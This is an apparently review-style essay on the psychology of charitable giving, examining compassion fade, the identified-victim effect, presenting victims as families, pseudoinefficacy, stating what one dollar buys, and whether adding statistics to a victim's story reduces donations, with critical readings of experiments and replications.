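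The identified-victim effect also looks weak in pooled data. Hart and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.05. A later reanalysis adjusted for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones, and reduced the estimate to 0.002. Hart's studies could reliably detect only effects of about 0.11 or more, so they could have missed a very small effect, but a fundraiser wouldn't gain much from one that small.

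Butts, Lunt and colleagues (2019), in *Helping one or helping many?*, pooled the research on compassion fade. They write that it has often been demonstrated, but that explanations differ. They also examined whether the relationship between group size and helping depends on the type of threat, including how severe, certain and long-lasting it is. The type of threat could matter a great deal. Västfjäll and colleagues point out that sudden disasters can attract huge sums, such as more than $4 billion after Hurricane Katrina. Hurricane coverage is vivid and full of individual stories, while chronic hunger gets little such coverage.

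The null results are a problem for anyone who hopes to use the singularity effect. If one person attracts no more help than a group, a charity gains nothing by making the group seem like one person. The results are also discouraging for anyone who wants people to respond to scale, because eight children still received no more help than one.

### Too little feeling, or feeling held back

Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, offer a different explanation for compassion fade. They suggest people could feel a great deal for a large group but stop themselves because they expect the feeling to be overwhelming or to cost them money. In a preliminary study, 61 students rated how expensive it would be to help one child or eight children from Darfur, Sudan. The average rating was 3.31 out of 7 for one child and 4.47 for eight.

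They then told some of 120 students to expect a request for a donation. Only the students who expected this request felt less compassion for eight children than for one. In a second experiment, the decline appeared only in people who were skilled at controlling their emotions. In a third, it appeared in people told to dampen their feelings but not in people told to experience them. If groups couldn't arouse much emotion, none of these conditions should have mattered.

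Participants in the last two experiments also moved a slider to report their feelings second by second. They never felt as much compassion for the group as for one child, and there was no early surge for the group that they then pushed down. Cameron and Payne take this as a sign that people hold back their compassion in advance, but Slovic's account predicts the same pattern.

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If Slovic is right, a charity should make the group easier to picture. If Cameron and Payne are right, the charity should make helping seem cheaper, or describe the victims before it mentions money.

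Västfjäll and colleagues object that suppressed distress can't easily explain their own results, in which a loss of positive feeling predicted smaller donations. A replication, *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022), raised a more serious problem. It repeated the first Darfur experiment with 1,177 Americans, almost ten times the original sample. It also criticises the original compassion scale, which asked everyone whether it was appropriate to give money and so may have made even the comparison group think about donating.

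In the replication, people felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a request. Their mood also worsened more after seeing eight. Hypothetical donations didn't differ significantly. This weakens both explanations, because there was no compassion fade to explain. The replication didn't cover the experiments on emotional skill and instructions, so those results still give the motivation account some support.

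Both explanations could be partly right. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* describes them as compatible. For example, someone may find eight children hard to picture and also welcome a reason not to try.

### Turning eight children into a family

Entitativity is psychologists' term for how much people see a collection of individuals as a single unit. A family has a lot of it, while strangers waiting for the same bus have very little. If people feel less for many victims because they don't see them as a unit, presenting the victims as one group should make people feel more.

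In *More for the many* (2013), Smith, Faro and Burson tested this idea with an appeal for six children. According to Västfjäll and colleagues, people donated far more when the six were presented as siblings than when they were presented as unrelated. People also gave more to help endangered animals when the animals appeared to move in unison.

Västfjäll and colleagues then tested the idea with their own materials on 131 Swedish students, about 26 per group. The materials showed unrelated children in separate photographs and related children together in one photograph, above a request to help "the family". The gifts were hypothetical.

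| What the students saw | Average offer (kronor) | Offer per child | Perceived need (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child | 31.8 | 31.8 | 3.0 |
| Two unrelated children | 25.9 | 13.0 | 2.7 |
| Eight unrelated children | 20.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Family of two children | 32.9 | 16.5 | 3.1 |
| Family of eight children | 32.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Calling the eight children a family raised the average offer by about 60 per cent, to the same level as the offer for one child. The evidence for the smaller family is weaker, because its increase is significant only on a one-sided test.

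The students' feelings are also weak evidence for Slovic's explanation over Cameron and Payne's. The family of eight aroused more negative feeling than the eight unrelated children (3.2 against 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 5), yet students offered the family more. If they had been protecting themselves from distress, they should have offered the family less.

But it is hard to tell why the family appeals raised more, because they changed both the relationship and the photograph. The photograph alone probably isn't enough, since Kogut and Ritov also showed their eight children in one group portrait, and that group still attracted less than a single child. Students may instead have given more because they thought a household with eight hungry children must be especially poor. They did rate the family of eight as needing more help than the eight unrelated children. If that explains the larger offers,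 unity may have had little effect.

Hart and colleagues suggest that their own appeals may have unified the victims by accident, because readers may have seen people from one country as a group. That would help explain why the number of victims made no difference. However, almost any group of victims shares a country, an illness or a disaster. Unless researchers measure entitativity (how unified a group seems) before they look at the donations, they can use it to explain nearly any result.

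### Eight people who count as one

Presenting the children as a family raised the amount that students offered, but it didn't make them respond to the number of children. They offered slightly less for a family of eight than for a family of two. A proportional offer for eight would have been about 132 kronor. From one child to eight, the elasticity was about −0.22 when the children were unrelated and almost 0 when they were a family. So this presentation removed compassion fade but not scope insensitivity, and the task that strengthened collectivist values had much the same effect. With so few students per group, the study could have missed a modest response to family size, but not a proportional one.

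Slovic's account gives reason to expect this. If donors help a family because they see it as a single unit, there is no obvious way for its size to affect their feelings. Västfjäll and colleagues suggest that donors might also see a village, a school or even a country as a unit. They may be right, but seeing each group as one unit gives donors no more reason to help a country of 50 million people than a village of 500.

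Presenting victims as one group can even make people pay less attention to the number of lives. In *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking*, Bartels and Burnett (2011) asked 30 students to choose between programmes, for example one that would save 14 of 17 lives and one that would save 15 of 175. Each life was shown as a small figure on a computer screen. For some students, the figures marched in together like an army, and for others, each figure came in along its own path. All the students then saw the same final picture, with the survivors in colour.

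Students who saw the figures march together averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 (a strong preference for saving more lives) to 1 (a strong preference for saving a larger share), compared with 0.34 for those who saw them arrive separately. In a second experiment, 50 students judged which choice was morally obligatory. Their answers showed a similar shift, mostly among those who saw the issue as closely tied to their moral values.

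These samples are small, and the movement was a weak way to create unity, since people in a pre-test rated even the separately moving figures as slightly more like a group than like individuals. Still, the explanation is plausible. People who see 175 refugees as a single group would notice that saving 15 leaves most of the group to die, while people who see them as separate individuals would count each rescue as a success.

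If unity increases concern for the group as a whole, this result is consistent with the finding that animals attracted more money when they moved in unison. Presenting victims as one group would then strengthen an appeal that promises to help the whole group, but make a programme that can reach only a small part of it look worse. Charities can usually reach only a small part of the group in a large disaster, so this seriously limits the remedy.

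### Groups that people dislike

Presenting victims as one group can also backfire when donors think badly of them. Smith, Faro and Burson found that seeing victims as a unified group increases concern and donations when the victims share good traits, and reduces both when they share bad ones. An appeal for sick children can safely present them as a group, but an appeal for prisoners might do better to describe them one at a time. Refugees are a harder case because readers disagree about them, so presenting them as a group could make some readers more generous and others less.

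Some researchers have tried emphasising individuals instead. Cooley and colleagues found in 2017 that people felt more sympathy for "people in a group" than for "a group of people", apparently because the first wording made them think more about the members' minds. Garinther (2021), in *Framing Effects in Persuasive Messaging*, repeated the test with university students and got largely the same result for an accounting firm of 15 people. With refugees, the wording seemed to make people see the group as more capable of feelings such as pain and hunger, but it didn't increase their wish to help or their donations, which were also no higher or lower than for a single refugee.

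Pimentel and Kalyanaraman tried to make the donor part of the group. People wore a headset and a vibrating backpack and swam through a virtual reef as a sea turtle, avoiding boats and nets. In a field experiment with 90 people, this offset the decline in concern as the number of victims rose. But in a follow-up, people who had swum as turtles gave more when they saw one injured turtle than when they saw seven. The pattern reversed when the victims belonged to another species. The follow-up had only 25 participants across four conditions, so both of its results are weak evidence.

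### One mark for each person

Chart designers have tried to remind readers that large numbers represent people by drawing one mark for each person, often a small human figure, instead of a plain bar. Unlike a family portrait, such a chart also shows scale, because a thousand deaths fill ten times as much of the page as a hundred.

These designs have very small measured effects on compassion and giving. Slovic's model suggests this is because a stick figure has no face or story, so it gives readers little to picture, and a page full of them divides attention even more than eight photographs do. Adding a name and a face to each figure would make the victims easier to picture but would divide attention further.

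The marks also become impractical at the scale where people most need help with numbers. Researchers used a sheet of 25,000 dots to explain the risk of dying in a car crash. At one dot per person, 100 million deaths would take 4,000 of those sheets, and a reader who looked at the first few would have little reason to go through the rest.

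## The case for showing what one contribution achieves

A page with thousands of dots can also discourage people, because it shows how little one gift would change. On this view, people may grasp a large number and care about it, but not give because their own help seems pointless. The remedy is to leave out the total and show what one contribution does, such as paying for one family's mosquito net.

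Sometimes a small contribution really is pointless. If a bridge costs $10,000 and a village can raise only $200, the $200 buys nothing. But if $5 cures a sick child, it does as much good when a million other children are ill as when ten are. Withholding the $5 because other children can't be helped is called pseudoinefficacy.

### Children out of reach

In *Pseudoinefficacy*, Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) tested whether people give less when there is even one child they cannot help. They gave 94 Swedish students 70 kronor each in coins, an envelope and an appeal from Save the Children. Some students read about one child, either Rokia or Moussa. Others read about both but were told that their money would go to "Rokia or Moussa". Students who read about one child gave 26.5 kronor on average, while those who read about both gave 20.2 and felt less positive about giving.

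The drop may not be due to the child who would miss out, though. In the team's earlier study of Rokia and Moussa, gifts also fell slightly when the money would help both children, so just seeing two children could account for some of the difference.

The later experiments measured warm glow (the pleasant feeling people get from doing good) rather than donations. In one, 543 Americans rated how much warm glow they would expect from donating, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the harshest version, a child called Ofelo faced starvation and six other children needed clean water and medicine, but the donor could help only Ofelo. Each person rated one version first and then the others.

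| Children the donor could help | Children out of reach | Average first rating | Average among people who rated all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 54.9 | 53.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 47.1 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 60.4 | 51.4 |

The evidence in the last column is much stronger than the evidence from the first ratings. The paper reports that first ratings fell significantly as more children were out of reach, but answers varied so widely that a simple comparison of 54.9 with 47.1 falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The highest first rating also went to helping two children and leaving one out, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

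The effect was clearer when people saw every version, which is surprising because comparison usually helps people ignore irrelevant differences. In another experiment, students rated how much warm glow they would expect from helping six children but not a seventh, then two but not a third, then one but not a second, and finally one child alone. They expected less as the number they could help fell from six to one, but they expected the most from helping the child alone, more even than from helping six and leaving out a seventh.

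### Futility or bad feeling

Pseudoinefficacy probably occurs because people's bad feelings spread to the good deed, although the name suggests a mistaken belief that help won't work. In two further experiments by Västfjäll and colleagues, replacing the six unreachable children with neutral shapes did not significantly reduce warm glow. Unpleasant pictures, such as one of a shark, reduced it about as much as the children did, even though a shark has no bearing on what a donation achieves.

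If that is right, removing upsetting pictures might work as well as explaining what a gift does. But upsetting pictures can raise money, since Kogut and Ritov found that students who felt more distressed offered more. Only the first of these experiments measured both feelings and gifts, so it's unclear how much money a charity would lose if warm glow fell by a few points.

Västfjäll and colleagues advise charities to delete or play down references to the larger need. They criticise one charity for putting "3 million in need" above a picture of a starving child. They also suggest telling donors that their bad feelings come from the children they can't help, or adapting the philosopher Peter Singer's story about a child drowning in a pond. In their version, a second child is drowning too far out to reach, and the reader has to say whether that is a reason to leave the first. They didn't test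 any of these ideas.

### Making help specific

A charity can describe the help in more detail instead of hiding the need. Cryder, Loewenstein and Scheines (2013), in *The donor is in the details*, paid 119 people on the street in an American city $2 to take a short survey and let them give some or all of it to Oxfam. Some read that Oxfam provides a broad range of aid around the world. Others read an example of how it ensures that villagers in West Africa have clean water. People gave an average of 48 cents after the general description and 88 cents after the example.

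Both descriptions promised that the money would go towards "one of Oxfam's greatest needs", so the example changed what donors pictured without changing what their money would do.

In a second experiment, 94 people could give to either Oxfam or Nothing But Nets, a charity that provides mosquito nets to families in Africa. Oxfam got an average of 40 cents and Nothing But Nets got 74. This comparison is less controlled because the two charities differ in more than how specific their work is.

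Details could increase donations by making the help tangible, meaning easy to picture, or by convincing donors that their money will make a difference. The details in both experiments also increased sympathy. Cryder and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in a third experiment, in which 197 people online said how much they would hypothetically give to Oxfam. One group read a general description. Another also read that Oxfam provides people with "clean" water, and the third read the same description with "bottled" in place of "clean".

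| Description of Oxfam | Average offer | Ease of picturing the help | Expected impact | Sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | $7.54 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| With clean water | $10.25 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| With bottled water | $6.95 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.4 |

People found bottled water just as easy to picture as clean water, but it raised no more money than the general description. A tangible detail therefore seems to help only if it also makes the gift seem useful. People who read about bottled water expected about as much impact as those who read no details, which suggests the appeal didn't fall short because bottled water sounded wasteful and made people think less of Oxfam.

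The evidence from the street experiments is weaker. People answered the questions about impact after deciding what to give, so some may have been justifying their choice. The two impact questions also gave inconsistent results. In the first experiment, details made people more likely to call a donation valuable, but not significantly more likely to say it would make a positive difference. In the second, details made people more likely to say it would make a positive difference, but not significantly more likely to call it valuable.

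### Scientific evidence in the post

Charities can also back up a promise of impact with research. Karlan and Wood (2014), in *The Effect of Effectiveness*, tested this with Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that supports small loans and business training in poor countries. In 2007 and 2008 the charity sent 34,673 letters to 21,643 previous donors. Every letter included a story about a woman in the programme. Some also described research in Peru, and the 2008 version of these reported that women offered loans with training had 16 per cent higher profits.

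About 17 per cent of the letters led to a gift, with or without the evidence, and the average amount didn't change significantly either. But the effect of the evidence depended on how much people had given before. According to J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, a summary from a research centre that promotes randomised trials, people who had previously given $100 or more gave $12.98 more than the comparison group's average of $92.17. Among smaller donors, the share who gave fell by 1.4 percentage points from 27.5 per cent. These figures seem to cover only people who had given in the past year.

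Karlan and Wood explain the split with a model of what a donor gets from giving:

U = c + βA(γg) + (1 − β)eW(g)

Here c is the money the donor keeps, g is the gift, and γ is how much good each dollar seems to do. A is the satisfaction of doing good, W is the warm glow of giving, and e is the donor's emotional attachment to the charity. The weight β is near 1 for donors who care mainly about results and near 0 for those who give mainly for the warm glow. Scientific evidence raises γ but may lower e by distracting from the story, so it could encourage donors who care mainly about results and put off those who give mainly for the warm glow. Karlan and Wood argue that larger donors are more likely to care mainly about results.

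Even a donor who cares only about results might not give more after learning that each dollar does more good than expected. If each dollar does twice as much good, someone who wants to help ten people can do it for half the money. In the model, better evidence raises gifts only if the chance to do more good per dollar outweighs the wish to save money.

The split between donors could also be a fluke. When Karlan and Wood divided donors into four groups by the size of their last gift, the change wasn't significant in any of them. Large donors may be richer or better educated, and the researchers could check this only with neighbourhood averages. A literature review, *Previous experimental evidence (ours and others)*, adds that the researchers hadn't registered the split in advance, and that the 2007 letter replaced part of the woman's story with the evidence. Donors may have been put off by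 the loss of that part of the story rather than by the science. The letters never said what a dollar would achieve, so the experiment didn't test selling help by the unit.

### What one dollar buys

*Impact Matters for Giving at Checkout* (Athey, Cerosimo and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea on a much larger scale, using requests for $1 that online shoppers saw as they paid with PayPal. The test covered 1.4 million users and a little-known charity fighting global poverty, according to *New Research Could Help Nonprofits Attract Millions of Online Donors* (Savchuk, 2024). Telling users that $1 would give two people safe water for a year nearly quadrupled the donation rate compared with no description, and did almost 60 per cent better than mentioning safe water without numbers. Adding that a charity rating group had estimated the figure made people less likely to give.

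An earlier test on eBay seemed to show the opposite. In *Intuitive Donating*, Horn and Karlan (2018) analysed 38.9 million purchases and concluded that stating the impact of $1 did not improve donation rates, but their results differed greatly between charities. The table shows donations per 1,000 purchases for two of the messages.

| Charity | "Low overhead expenses" | What $1 provides |
|---|---|---|
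| Innovations for Poverty Action | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Pratham | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| UNICEF | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| All three | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Donations were about twice as common with the line about impact for the two less famous charities, but less than half as common for UNICEF. The comparison is rough because the mix of messages changed from week to week and these averages don't adjust for that. The offers also differed, from 40 days of clean water through UNICEF to two years of deworming medicine through Innovations for Poverty Action. Still, if little-known charities gain most, that would fit the PayPal result and a study by Baris Yoruk that Karlan and Wood describe, in which a higher star rating raised donations to relatively unknown charities but not to well-known ones. People who already trust UNICEF may learn less from a figure about its impact.

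Donors may also respond only when the figure looks like a bargain. *The Impact of Impact Information on Donor Behavior*, an unfinished draft, reports two tests in which an American relief charity added impact per dollar to half of its Thanksgiving emails. In 2018, with 182,594 recipients, figures that the draft calls "unrealistic" raised the number of donations by roughly 50 to 150 per cent. In 2019, with 79,754 recipients, the effect of more realistic figures was between an 80 per cent fall and a 40 per cent rise. The second range is too wide to rule out a useful benefit, but if only exaggerated figures raise donations, charities can't honestly use them.

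*What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, which combines 21 systematic reviews, lists describing a donation's impact among the four methods with the most robust evidence. But the average effect across all the methods it covers was small, a correlation of 0.08.

### Equal support for unequal problems

These tests show whether people give more, but not whether they would give more to a larger problem. The main objection to telling donors what a small sum such as $5 buys is that it may work by hiding the size of the problem. Such an appeal need not mention the whole group in need, whereas unit asking starts with one person and then asks about the group.

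Suppose two diseases each cost $5 per child to cure, but one affects 20,000 children and the other affects 2 million. A charity sends 100,000 households an appeal for the first disease and another 100,000 an appeal for the second. Both appeals say "$5 cures one child", and 4,000 households in each group give $25.

| | Smaller disease | Larger disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick children | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
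| Money raised | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Children cured | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Children still sick | 0 | 1,980,000 |

One problem is a hundred times as large as the other but attracts the same support, so the scope elasticity is 0. Still, no donor has made a mistake, because every $5 cured a child. The reply to the objection is that an appeal is meant to get people to act. If an appeal that opened with the 2 million sick children had raised only $60,000, donors would have known more about the disease, but 8,000 fewer children would have recovered. Whether mentioning the total reduces gifts is disputed, but if it does, a charity that treats children has a good reason to leave it out.

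That reply is convincing for small donations, as long as there are still children to treat, but much less so for decisions about the whole problem. Suppose $1 million of research could produce a drug that cuts the cost of a cure from $5 to $1. The drug would save at most $80,000 for the smaller disease but could save $8 million for the larger one. A government that knew only the price of one cure couldn't tell which research to fund, and voters who had seen only the two appeals would have no reason to prefer either.

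### When the result is hard to trace

Selling help by the unit requires that someone has measured what the programme achieves and that the next donation buys more of the same. Average costs can mislead. A clinic that has spent $500,000 on curing 100,000 children has an average cost of $5 per cure, but the next cure may cost $50 if the remaining patients live in remote villages. The donation also has to go where the appeal implies. Nothing But Nets promised that gifts would go directly towards a net, whereas the Oxfam example described only one of many possible uses.

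Prevention is harder to present this way. Cryder and colleagues point out that a disaster that hasn't happened has no victims to feel sympathy for, and successful prevention leaves nothing to show donors. They suggest that large charities can raise money with tangible projects and spend some of it on prevention. This may do a lot of good, but donors still won't learn why prevention matters.

The link is weaker still when no individual act has a measurable effect. A petition with 100,001 signatures will usually achieve the same as one with 100,000, so a campaign can't honestly promise that one signature will protect one child. A single vote almost never decides a national election, and messages that ask people to contact a politician, including some about AI risk, have the same problem.

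An act can still be worth doing because it has a small chance of making a large difference. Suppose a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The total benefit is $30 billion, so the vote is worth $3,000 to the public on average. If the result mattered to only 3 million people, the same vote would be worth $30. In this case, an appeal that hid the size of the problem would leave out the main reason to act. But the calculation may not persuade people who find 1 in 10 million hard to grasp.

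A campaign could instead describe what people achieved together, for example by naming a law that changed after an earlier petition. The first Oxfam experiment gives some reason to think this could work, because an example of the charity's work increased donations even though it didn't show what any one gift would do. But signing a petition may feel different from donating.

Being one of many may also weaken people's sense of impact. *Donor Retention in Online Crowdfunding Communities* (2015) examined DonorsChoose, a site where American teachers ask for classroom supplies. Of the first-time donors whose projects reached their goal, 32 per cent returned after supporting a small project, compared with 23 per cent after a large one. The paper suggests that donors feel more personal impact when fewer people share the cost, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. If sharing the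 credit does discourage people, it will be hard to convince someone that their signature matters on a petition that already has a million.

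## Does adding statistics to a story reduce giving?

An appeal that describes only what one gift achieves doesn't tell donors how large the problem is. A charity can also tell one person's story and then give the figures. Many designers and journalists do this because they think the story gets people's attention and the statistics then show how many others are in the same position. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* cites *Abandoned at Sea*, an online feature that combines a Rohingya refugee's recorded voice with maps of refugees' journeys by boat.

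Slovic and others think statistics counteract a story's effect on giving. If people give because they feel something for one person, a reminder of millions of others may weaken that feeling or make them stop and calculate. A charity would then raise more money by leaving the statistics out.

To test whether adding statistics reduces giving, an experiment has to compare an appeal that has only the story with one that has both the story and the statistics. Many of the experiments cited on this question instead compare a story alone with statistics alone, which tests the identified-victim effect. They don't show what happens when a charity combines the two, because a story could raise more money than statistics and still raise just as much with statistics added.

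### Rokia and eleven million others

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested a story, a set of statistics and a combination of both. An experimenter approached 159 people who were sitting alone on a university campus in Pennsylvania and paid them $5 to fill in a survey about technology. They received the payment in one-dollar bills, along with an envelope and a letter from Save the Children. They could put any of the money in the envelope and seal it, so the experimenter didn't see how much they gave.

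Some of the letters showed a photograph of Rokia, the seven-year-old girl from Mali whose case Västfjäll and colleagues later used in their Swedish experiments. Readers learned that she was desperately poor, might starve, and would receive their money. Other letters listed facts about hunger in Africa, for example that food shortages affected more than three million children in Malawi and that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food at once. The remaining letters included both Rokia's story and the facts.

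| Appeal | Average gift | Share of the $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.38 | 48% |
| Statistics | $1.14 | 23% |
| Rokia and statistics | $1.43 | 29% |

Adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift by 95 cents, or 40 per cent. That drop is statistically significant, as is the difference between the story alone and the statistics alone. The average gift was 29 cents higher with the combination than with the statistics alone, but that difference could easily be chance. So the experiment doesn't show that adding a story helps a charity that has to give figures anyway.

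The true loss could plausibly be anything from about 20 cents to $1.70, because each group had only about 53 people and the paper's test results imply that gifts had a standard deviation of about $2. With groups of that size, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if it was about $1.10 or more. When such a small experiment finds a significant effect, its estimate tends to be too high, because a lower estimate wouldn't have reached significance.

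Also, Rokia lived in Mali, but the statistics were about Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. Someone who read both might reasonably have wondered why the money was going to a girl in Mali when 11 million Ethiopians needed food immediately. Figures on hungry children in Mali might have reduced donations less, but nobody in this experiment saw any.

The letter about Rokia explained how Save the Children would help her, including with food, schooling and basic medical care, while the list of statistics described only the problem. Cryder and colleagues found that people give more when an appeal includes a useful detail about the help, so the letter may have raised more than the statistics partly because it described a plan, not just because it showed her face.

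Small and colleagues argue that statistics make people think more analytically, which overrides their sympathy for Rokia. They acknowledge that people may instead have felt that $5 would make no real difference to such a large problem. The two explanations lead to different advice. If people felt their gift would be futile, a charity could give the figures and then explain what $5 does for one child. If the statistics made people more analytical, that explanation might only add to the effect. Gifts fell when statistics were added to Rokia's story, but the paper gives no ratings of people's feelings for this experiment, so it can't show whether sympathy fell too or which explanation is right. The researchers turned to priming to separate the two.

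### Trying to find the effect again

A larger test of the same idea, Maier, Wong and Feldman's *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2024), found no identified-victim effect. Whether the victim was identified explained about 0 per cent of the variation in gifts, and at most about 0.3 per cent. For two groups of equal size, 0.3 per cent means a difference in average gifts of about 0.11 standard deviations, compared with about 0.6 between the Rokia and statistics groups in the original experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* entry, part of an online atlas of replications, lists this test as the only attempt to repeat the original work and records it as failed.

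Adding statistics to a girl's story is usually expected to reduce giving because it removes the story's advantage over statistics alone. If the story raises no more than statistics do, that reason no longer applies. The two together could still raise less than either alone, so the result doesn't rule out that adding statistics reduces giving.

The replication asked for hypothetical donations instead of real ones. People can easily be generous to everyone when the gift is imaginary, whereas a photograph might matter more to someone holding five one-dollar bills. The null result therefore doesn't prove that a second run on the Pennsylvania campus would have found no difference between Rokia and the statistics. But imaginary money can't be the whole explanation for the failure to replicate. Kogut and Ritov found their effect with hypothetical gifts as well as real ones, and Hart and colleagues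 found no effect when people could give away part of a possible $50 prize. And if the effect appears only when a researcher hands people cash in person, it has little bearing on an appeal that someone reads on a phone.

The pooled evidence depends on how researchers treat missing studies. The meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.05 combined 41 comparisons from 13 articles. That correlation means that identifying a victim raises gifts by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The average was 0.10 when the appeal identified one person and −0.09 when it identified a group, though the group average was not clearly different from zero. In studies with real contributions, the average was 0.08. This slightly supports the idea that hypothetical gifts hide the effect, although results for real and hypothetical gifts didn't differ significantly.

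A plot of that meta-analysis's results showed little sign of publication bias. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same comparisons with a more formal method and found moderate evidence of it. Their adjusted estimate was 0.002, and the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The three studies with the greatest statistical power had all found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

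The estimates differ so much partly because the original meta-analysis assumed that the true effect varies from study to study. That assumption gives small studies more influence than their size alone would, and small studies are also the most likely to go unpublished when they find no effect. The lower estimate is more believable as an average. There could still be a real effect in some situations, and the original meta-analysis suggests a few candidates, such as appeals with a photograph of one poor child. But the researchers checked 15 features of the studies, so a few were likely to look promising by chance.

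### Five and a half minutes on Somalia

In *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, the most direct recent test of combining stories with statistics, Elsie Lee-Robbins and Eytan Adar showed people one of three videos about a drought in Somalia that affected seven million people. The personal video used photographs and stories of individual Somalis and their families from an essay by the UN's humanitarian office. The data video used maps and charts, mostly from the same office's annual report. The third alternated between the two. Afterwards, people could give away any part of a real $2 bonus.

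| Video | People | Average gift | Share of the $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal stories | 150 | $1.02 | 51% |
| Data | 158 | $0.86 | 43% |
| Mixture | 152 | $0.75 | 38% |

The only significant difference was between the personal stories and the mixture. People who saw the mixture gave 27 cents less on average, a drop of about 25%, and the gap in the paper's regression is 31 cents. Given the spread of the answers, the true gap could plausibly be from about 10 to 50 cents. About a third of people gave nothing and almost as many gave the full $2.

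The mixed video was no longer than the others, so it contained half of the stories and half of the charts. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a charity replaces half of a story with statistics, which is a more drastic change than adding statistics to a complete story. Fundraisers face that choice when their airtime or page space is fixed, but not when they can make a letter one paragraph longer.

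Losing half of the stories probably explains only part of the drop. If each minute of story and each minute of data had its own fixed effect on gifts, the mixture would have raised about 94 cents, halfway between the other two videos, but it raised 19 cents less. Each video covered displacement, hunger and relief efforts, and the mixture alternated between stories and charts throughout. The researchers suggest that several messages may work less well than one, or that the repeated switching made the video less effective. A video that told one family's story from beginning to end and then gave a single figure might avoid this problem.

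The video results give little support to the claim that numbers reduce giving by weakening feeling. People rated how upset, sympathetic and close to Somalis they felt, how responsible they felt for helping, and how much difference they thought they could make. The type of video had no significant overall effect on any of these ratings. People who saw the personal video were somewhat more upset than people who saw the data (3.4 against 3.1 out of 5), but that doesn't explain why the mixture raised the least. Being less upset accounted for only about 6 cents of the 31-cent gap in giving between the personal video and the mixture, and that 6 cents could be chance.

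The ratings don't support the futility explanation either, since people who saw the story with statistics were not significantly less likely to think they could make a difference. Perhaps the scales were too crude to detect an effect. Sympathy averaged 4.4 out of 5, which left little room for the groups to differ. But in their unit-asking experiments, Moche and colleagues also found a weak link between the feelings a story arouses and the money it raises.

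Adding statistics to the story reduced gifts by 40 per cent in the Rokia experiment and by about a quarter in the Somalia experiment, but the experiments differed in how the combination compared with the statistics alone. With Rokia, the combination raised slightly more, as it would if the statistics had cancelled most of the story's appeal. With Somalia, it raised less, which suggests that the story and the statistics interfered with each other. Both differences were small enough to be chance, so the experiments may not really disagree.

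### Adding an argument instead of figures

If statistics reduce gifts by making people think, other prompts to think should do the same. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) tested a philosophical argument in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*. The argument used Peter Singer's comparison between a child drowning in a nearby pond and a child dying in a distant country, and added that evolution may explain why people care more about nearby victims. The team, which included Slovic and Singer, analysed answers from 975 Americans. Each had a chance of winning $100 and decided beforehand how much of it to give to a highly rated charity working on global poverty.

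| What people read first | Average promised gift |
|---|---|
| No appeal | $35.66 |
| The argument | $41.83 |
| A child's photograph and story | $45.51 |
| The child, then the argument | $43.94 |
| The argument, then the child | $47.40 |

The argument and the child's story each raised more than no appeal, but the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance. Combining the two, in either order, raised about as much as the story alone. The researchers had expected the combination to raise the most, particularly with the story first.

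Across both orders, the combined appeals averaged about $45.60, almost exactly the same as the child's story alone. The true difference could plausibly be about $6 in either direction. That rules out a 40 per cent loss like the one in the Rokia experiment, which would have been about $18. But people promised more than $35 without any appeal, so the child's story added only about $10. Adding the argument could have removed half of that increase without the study detecting it.

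So reading something rational after a child's story doesn't necessarily put people off giving. But the lack of numbers wasn't the only difference between the argument and the Rokia statistics. The argument was designed to persuade people to give and addressed a common excuse for not giving, whereas the statistics described hunger, and readers had to work out for themselves why that was a reason to help Rokia. A charity worried that its figures might reduce giving could explain what follows from them, for instance that the same treatment would work for the other children too.

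Hart and colleagues come closest to a large test of adding figures to a story. Their appeal for millions of single mothers, with one woman as an example, did no worse than the appeal about one woman alone. Their sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a drop as large as the one with Rokia. The figures may have done no harm because the woman was one of the millions they described, whereas the figures in Rokia's letter were about people in four other countries. It may also be that the appeal about one woman had no advantage in the first place.

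### When the request is for a policy

Voters have more reason than donors to ask how many people are affected, because a law applies to a whole population rather than to one person like Rokia. They may also care whose fault the problem is. If a campaign for speed cameras features one crash, readers wonder whether the driver was drunk. They are less likely to wonder this if the campaign gives the yearly number of deaths on that road, because one driver's habits can't explain the total.

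Childhood obesity is the clearest example. According to *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, a 2013 study by Barry, Brescoll and Gollust shows that focusing on individuals can reduce support for prevention when the public tends to see the problem as a personal failing, and that a more general description did better. Kogut found in 2011 that identifying a victim can reduce help when people hold that victim responsible. So the kind of story that raises money for a starving child could reduce votes for a tax on sugary drinks.

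Blame doesn't always have this effect. Some people blame single mothers for being poor. But in Hart and colleagues' study, one mother's story didn't lower support for government aid, and the statistics didn't raise it.

Hart and colleagues suggest that an average like this could hide opposite reactions that cancel out. People who think less analytically may respond more to one person, while people who want their help to do as much good as possible may respond more to statistics. If so, a legislator's staff and a tabloid's readers could need different versions of the same message. This is speculation, since the experiment didn't sort people in this way.

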